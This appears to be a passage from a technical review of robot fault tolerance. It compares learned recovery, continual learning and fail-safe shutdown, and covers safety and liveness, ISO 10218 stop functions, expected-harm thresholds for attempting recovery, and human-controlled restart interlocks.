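If learning makes a policy worse, the robot can reload an old version. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, automated this for robots in training. Their program trains for 30 attempts, then pauses learning and records the rewards from 20 more. It compares these with the rewards of each saved version:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big(R^{(i)}_{\text{now}} > R^{(j)}_{\text{before}}\big).$$

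With $M = 20$ there are 400 pairs, and $\rho$ is the share in which the current policy did better. If the current policy does better in fewer than 40 pairs against any saved version ($\rho < 0.1$), the program goes back to the version that beats it most clearly. Comparing pairs works even when rewards are very unevenly distributed, as they often were in these experiments.

On six simulated robots, this improved DDPG, an unstable learning method, in five cases and made little difference to a more stable method. It suits a deployed robot less well because the robot has to run a worse policy for 20 attempts before the test can reject it. The test also measures only reward, so it would keep a policy that had become faster by exceeding the speed limit.

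Lasting damage would also make the test keep reloading the old gait. The saved rewards come from a robot with four good legs, and a robot with a cracked shin will score lower however well it adapts. To avoid the reloading, an engineer would have to measure the old versions again on the damaged robot, which means making it walk on the bad leg.

### Should a deployed robot keep learning?

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that freezing a policy at deployment is usually a mistake. The argument covers systems that can't reach the best possible policy in training but still receive a trustworthy reward afterwards. Such systems face four kinds of change: their own actions alter their surroundings, the world or the hardware changes independently, people revise the goals, and situations arise that training never included. The paper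 argues that the best learner keeps learning as long as any of these changes continues.

One experiment used a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A program learned continually for 250,000 steps, and the researchers saved a frozen copy of it every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the program that kept learning on an ordinary pendulum, but they failed on the rusting one because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff joint requires.

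The safety objection is that engineers can thoroughly test a frozen policy and catalogue its failures before release, but can't do this for a policy that keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because as conditions drift it gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

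The reply shows that test results go out of date, but not that learning is the safer choice. Coursey and colleagues' results suggest that learning may not be safer right after a change. Two of the three case studies in the position paper are a code-completion tool and Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, where a mistake leads to a rejected suggestion or a longer wait. The condition about reward is also harder for a fallen robot to meet. A damaged sensor can corrupt the reward, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge, and the upside-down Ant learned the wrong thing from a working task reward.

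A stricter approach would check each update before the robot uses it. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) propose testing updates in a world model under human oversight. Their survey found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical ability, and that safeguards mostly do not account for changes to the robot's body. An update could also pass tests in a world model trained on an undamaged robot but fail on the damaged one.

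How much a robot should relearn depends partly on whether someone can come to repair it. Domberg and Schildbach give the example of a factory inspection robot with a faulty joint. It may need to learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, because more experiments could worsen the damage or endanger nearby equipment. No mechanic can reach a rover stuck on another planet, so it has to keep experimenting, even at the risk of breaking something else.

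## Self-stabilization and fail-safe shutdown compared

A robot that shuts down and waits for a mechanic gives up its task to stay safe. If it tries to resume work instead, it may finish the task but may also do harm in the process. Computer scientists analyse this choice by separating what a system must never do from what it must eventually do.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* means that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness property* means that some good thing eventually does. *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) gives the example of traffic lights at a junction. Safety requires that no two lights show green at once, and liveness requires that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. Lights that stay red forever satisfy the safety property but not the liveness property.

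A safety violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness violation is harder to establish, because no matter how long a driver has waited at a red light, it might still turn green.

Gärtner classifies systems by which properties they keep when a given kind of fault occurs.

| | Liveness kept | Liveness lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety kept** | Masking | Fail-safe |
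| **Safety lost** | Nonmasking | No fault tolerance |

A masking system hides the fault from its users, who may notice only a delay. A fail-safe system may stop working but never behaves unsafely. A nonmasking system may behave unsafely for a while, but then usually returns to correct behaviour. Self-stabilization is the most ambitious kind of nonmasking tolerance, because it requires recovery from every possible state. In 1999 Gärtner knew of only one commercial system that used a self-stabilizing algorithm, and attributed the lack of practical use to the period of incorrect behaviour before recovery.

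One system can respond differently to different faults. The ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket masked the failure of any single component. Its designers made it stop in a safe state after two failures in succession, because protecting the cargo and the launch site mattered more than launching.

Whether a robot's recovery is masking or nonmasking depends on how an engineer writes the safety requirement. Suppose a four-legged robot rolls over on an empty lawn, gets up and walks on. If the requirement is only that it never hits a person, the robot has masked the fall, but the recovery would be nonmasking if the same movements drove a leg into someone's hand.

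Shutdown can keep a robot safe, but it can't make the robot safe again once it has become unsafe. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kilograms and warns that a falling one could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. Switching the robot off would leave its weight on whoever was trapped. Shutdown therefore provides closure without convergence, while self-stabilization provides both but allows harm before the system converges.

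### Detectors and correctors

*Detectors and Correctors* (Arora and Kulkarni, 1998) examines what a fault-tolerant program has to contain. A *detector* maintains a signal that is on only when some condition is true. If the condition stays true, the signal eventually comes on, and it then stays on until the condition becomes false. A *corrector* does the same and also makes the condition true when it isn't, after which the program keeps it true.

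Their example is a program that reads a value from memory after a fault has removed the entry. The ordinary program returns an arbitrary value. A fail-safe version checks that the entry exists before reading it, so it may wait forever but never returns a wrong value. A nonmasking version fetches the missing entry from elsewhere but doesn't wait for it before reading, so it may return a wrong value before the right one. A masking version fetches the entry and reads it only after checking that it has arrived.

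Arora and Kulkarni proved that this pattern is general. Fail-safe programs contain a detector for each action of the ordinary program, nonmasking programs contain a corrector, and masking programs contain both. They assume that the fault-tolerant program behaves like the ordinary one when no faults occur. For detectors, they also assume that the designer has only added conditions and side effects to the ordinary program's actions. As in self-stabilization, they assume that faults eventually stop.

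A program "contains" a corrector, in the weak sense used here, if the program as a whole does a corrector's job, even if no separate part does. Dijkstra's ring has no explicit error check, but it satisfies the theorem because the whole ring acts as its own corrector.

The theorem covers programs but not a robot's hardware or surroundings, so it doesn't prove anything about a walking robot. It is still a useful guide to what engineers have to build. A safe shutdown needs a reliable detector and a safe way to stop, while a return to work also needs a corrector, such as a recovery policy. Gärtner likewise concludes that detection is easier than correction.

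Arora and Kulkarni's detectors let a robot move only while a signal confirms that its next action is safe, so the robot waits if the signal fails to appear. Most recovery schemes instead use alarms, which let the robot keep moving until they detect a fault, so it carries on if they miss one.

Factories already use a simple form of fail-safe shutdown. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, describes an *enabling device*, a switch that a worker holds while close to a robot. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, as a frightened person might.

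A robot on its back could combine both components by checking before each kick that nobody is within reach. It would then get up without breaking its safety requirement, as long as the check was reliable and any bystanders eventually moved away.

### How an industrial robot stops

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the current international safety standard for industrial robots, lists three stopping functions. A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually with a red button. A safety device, such as a scanner that senses someone approaching, triggers a *protective stop*. A *normal stop* is for routine occasions such as the end of a shift. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026) that the normal stop should also discourage people from misusing the emergency button.

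The companion standard, ISO 10218-2, requires *performance level* c by default for the emergency stop and the higher level d for the protective stop. Level c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d allows fewer than one. The lower requirement makes sense because the emergency stop is a backup that depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button. For that reason, Doosan Robotics, in *Safety-rated Stop Function*, instructs users not to treat it as a safeguard, and the manual *Robot stopping functions* contains the same warning.

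Learned recovery is far less reliable than this. The Go1 in the earlier example falls about once every 33 hours despite its recovery policy, which is about 30,000 times the failure rate that level d allows. The comparison is rough because performance levels measure control system failures, not whether the robot physically ends up safe.

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into categories by what happens to the motors' power. The table shows how Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, applies them.

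| Category | What happens | When the arm does this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | It exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault |
| 1 | The arm stops under control, then power goes off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The arm stops under control and holds its position with power on | Protective stop |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on the path.

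Even a robot arm with a fixed base can do harm by stopping. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* warns that an emergency stop cuts power to the gripper and may make it drop what it is holding. OSHA notes that an arm can fall on a worker if a hydraulic line loses pressure. If an arm stops with someone's hand clamped under it, its brakes will keep the hand trapped. ISO 10218-1 includes a clause on moving a robot without drive power, which is one way to free a trapped person.

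Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers in the European Union who follow the 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 have been presumed to meet the legal safety requirements that those standards cover. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), the list behind this presumption lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new machinery regulation replaces the present directive. The presumption will then need a new legal basis under the regulation.

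ISO 10218-1 covers robots in workplaces that exclude the public. Its exclusions include consumer robots, service robots in public places, and underwater, airborne and space robots. A robot on a lawn or in a shopping centre is therefore outside its scope.

### When stopping is not safe

Cutting the power keeps a robot safe only if the safe set is closed with the motors off, meaning that gravity, momentum and the surroundings cannot carry the robot out of it. The four robots below differ in how much has to keep working for them to stop safely.

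| Robot | If the motors lose power | A safer stop | What the safer stop needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm bolted to the floor | Brakes hold it still | Slow down along the path, then brake | A moment of controlled braking |
| Walking humanoid | It falls | Stand still, kneel or sit | A working balance controller |
| Drone with rotors | It falls | Land | Control all the way down and clear ground |
| Car in traffic | It coasts to a halt in its lane | Pull over and park | Steering, brakes, working sensors and a free space |

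Prather and Keller describe walking on two legs as "managed instability". *Beyond the Collision*, in Machine Design, warns that a humanoid's fall after a power cut may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A category 2 stop keeps the power on so that the robot can stand, which requires a working balance controller. If the balancing policy is itself faulty, this kind of stop leaves it controlling the robot's balance. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability".

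A drone that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 20 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A drone that still has power can hover while it computes its next action, but only until the battery runs low.

A stationary car is stable by itself, but other cars may run into it. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. If the car in front was travelling at the same speed and both cars brake equally hard, they collide if the gap between them was less than 45 metres. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane. But if the car has just hit someone who is now underneath it, pulling over would drag them along the road, so the right way to stop also depends on what has happened.

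Where a robot stops also matters for slow robots. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires steps to keep mobile robots from stopping where they would block emergency exits, fire alarms or fire extinguishers.

For a legged robot, the safer choice between self-stabilization and shutdown can change within a second. Cutting the power during a stumble guarantees a fall that the policy might have prevented. Once the robot is lying on the ground, cutting the power makes it safer to pick up.

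No finished international standard yet covers this problem for balancing robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, described the gap in a proposal for a new standard: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots that need active control to balance and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It will not cover drones, road vehicles or robots in homes. It was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. A European adoption project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

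### Recover or stop?

Suppose a recovery attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and does harm $H$ if it fails, while stopping does harm $S$. The attempt has the lower expected harm when

$$(1-p)\,H < S, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{S}{H}.$$

If a failed recovery by a robot arm would do 10 units of harm and stopping would do only 0.1, in lost work, recovery is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. Cutting power to a stumbling humanoid makes it fall. If that fall would do 2 units of harm and a failed recovery, which might carry the robot into a bystander, would do 10, recovery is worth trying if it succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. If a failed recovery would be no worse than the fall, any chance of success is enough.

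The formula assumes that a successful recovery is harmless. If success does harm $h$, the left-hand side becomes $(1-p)H + ph$.

Engineers rarely know $p$. If nine out of ten test recoveries of the humanoid succeeded, the estimate of 0.9 would favour attempting recovery. But a robot with a true success rate of only 0.61 would have about a one-in-20 chance of doing at least that well in ten tests. At that rate, attempting recovery would do 3.9 units of expected harm, almost twice as much as stopping. If 900 out of 1,000 tests succeeded, the same calculation would give a lower limit of about 0.88 for the success rate, and even at that limit recovery would do less expected harm than stopping.

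For a single decision, expected harm depends only on the average value of $p$, however uncertain $p$ is, so a designer who wants only to minimize expected harm can use the best estimate. A designer who also wants to avoid very bad outcomes has reason to use the lower limit, especially for a large fleet. All the robots share the same policy, so if its success rate is really 0.61, the designer has overestimated the chance of recovery in every fall.

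Doubt about whether the tests apply can also change the average. Suppose the humanoid recovers from 90 per cent of the kinds of fall it practised but only 30 per cent of other kinds, and there is an 80 per cent chance that this fall is one it practised. Then

$$p = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78,$$

which is just below the threshold, so the robot should stop. A perfect detector would let it try in the practised falls, with 1 unit of expected harm, and stop in the others, with 2. The average would be 1.2 units instead of 2. In this example, then, a good detector is valuable because it tells the robot when its recovery policy is worth using.

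### Recovery within limits

A designer can also reduce the harm from failure by limiting how long and how hard the robot tries to recover before it stops. Suppose these limits keep the harm from a failed attempt to 1 unit, and stopping afterwards still adds 2. A failure then does 3 units of harm instead of 10, and the required chance of success drops from 80 per cent to about 33 per cent.

The robot should not keep trying indefinitely, because each failed attempt makes it more likely that the fall is of a kind it did not practise. The table continues the example, assuming that attempts to recover from the same kind of fall succeed or fail independently.

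| Attempt | Chance of success if all earlier attempts failed | Expected further harm of trying once more, then stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.96 |
| 4 | 31% | 2.08 |

Stopping at any stage causes 2 units of harm, so the best plan is to try to recover up to three times and then stop. This plan's expected harm is about 0.53 units, roughly a quarter of the harm from stopping immediately.

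This works only if stopping stays as safe after each failed attempt as it was before. A fallen quadruped on flat ground can probably try several times, but a drone loses height with each failure, and a car may end up in the middle of a junction. Robots like the drone and the car need a further limit that ends the recovery attempt while they can still stop safely. Cinun and Hu's filter for the Go2 applies a similar test to ordinary walking commands.

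Limits on speed and force also make recovery less likely to succeed. When an industrial robot has to run at reduced speed, ISO 10218-2 caps it at 250 millimetres per second. That cap suits an arm that can safely move slowly, but a humanoid that has to move a foot 40 centimetres in 0.4 seconds to avoid falling needs four times that speed.

The policy and the safety stop can also interfere with each other, even if each might work well alone. Universal Robots' arms cut their power when they exceed a safety limit. A humanoid with the same rule might take a fast step to keep its balance, exceed its speed limit, lose power with one foot in the air and fall.

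Kulkarni and Arora (1998), in *Multitolerance in Distributed Reset*, faced the same difficulty in software. They argue that a system may need to recover from timing glitches, mask configuration changes and fail safely when there is a safety hazard. Their program resets all the machines in a network. When machines crash and restart, it never reports a reset as complete before it is. After arbitrary memory corruption, it may report completion too early for a while, but it eventually works correctly again. They had to prove that checks and repairs running at the same time didn't interfere with each other, since a check can disrupt a repair and a repair can make a check give a wrong answer.

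Gärtner adds that detection and correction mechanisms must themselves withstand the faults they protect against. A recovery policy should therefore not enforce its own time limit. If a separate timer and force limiter enforce the limits, engineers can certify those simple parts to a high performance level without proving that the neural network works. The robot still needs a safe way to stop when time runs out. For a humanoid that can't regain its balance, this may mean falling in a way it has been trained to fall. Kumar (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Fall prevention and safety in bipedal locomotion*, trained policies for recovering balance and for falling safely when recovery is physically impossible.

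### Who may restart the robot

Gärtner observes that an operator restarts a halted fail-safe system "reluctantly (but at least safely)". ISO 10218-1 covers preventing unexpected start-up and *restart interlocks*, which keep a stopped robot from moving again until someone resets it. Techman Robot tells people to leave the robot's reach and unload its tool before restarting it after an emergency stop. An older manual, *Precautions*, requires workplaces to write down the checks that workers must make before a restart. The procedure can be much simpler after a protective stop. On some Doosan arms, a worker can resume the job by pushing the arm.

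A good reason to leave this decision to a person is that the robot may not sense what is wrong. A Go1's readings may not show a cracked shin that its owner can see. People also approach stopped robots to help someone or look for the fault. If the robot then starts to get up, its recovery is an unexpected start-up.

This conflicts with self-stabilization, which requires a system to resume from any state without outside help. If a designer counted "stopped by a person" as a legitimate state, a memory fault could put the robot in that state, and it would stay stopped although nobody had stopped it. A program that overrode false stops would also override real ones, because the two would be identical in memory. A mechanical button that stays down until someone releases it avoids this problem, because corrupted memory can't press or release it. The robot can then be self-stabilizing whenever the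 button is up.

Human control can also fail. Someone who resets a robot 20 times a day after false alarms may start pressing the button without looking. Waiting for a person can also be dangerous if the robot has stopped across a fire exit.

Staying stopped is most damaging where nobody can reach the robot. If a rover on another planet stays stopped, it loses the rest of its mission, so $S$ may be as large as $H$. Recovery is then worth trying even with a small chance of success, and no bystander is at risk. The interlock requirements in ISO 10218-1 were written for workplaces with operators nearby, and the standard excludes space and underwater robots.

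People can sometimes keep authority over a distant machine, though. Many spacecraft have a safe mode, in which the craft points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps its radio working and waits for commands. The craft can enter this mode by itself, but engineers on Earth decide when it goes back to work. A robot under sea ice with no radio link can't receive instructions, so its operators have to decide before launch how many recovery attempts it may make, how much force it may use, and what it should do if they all fail.
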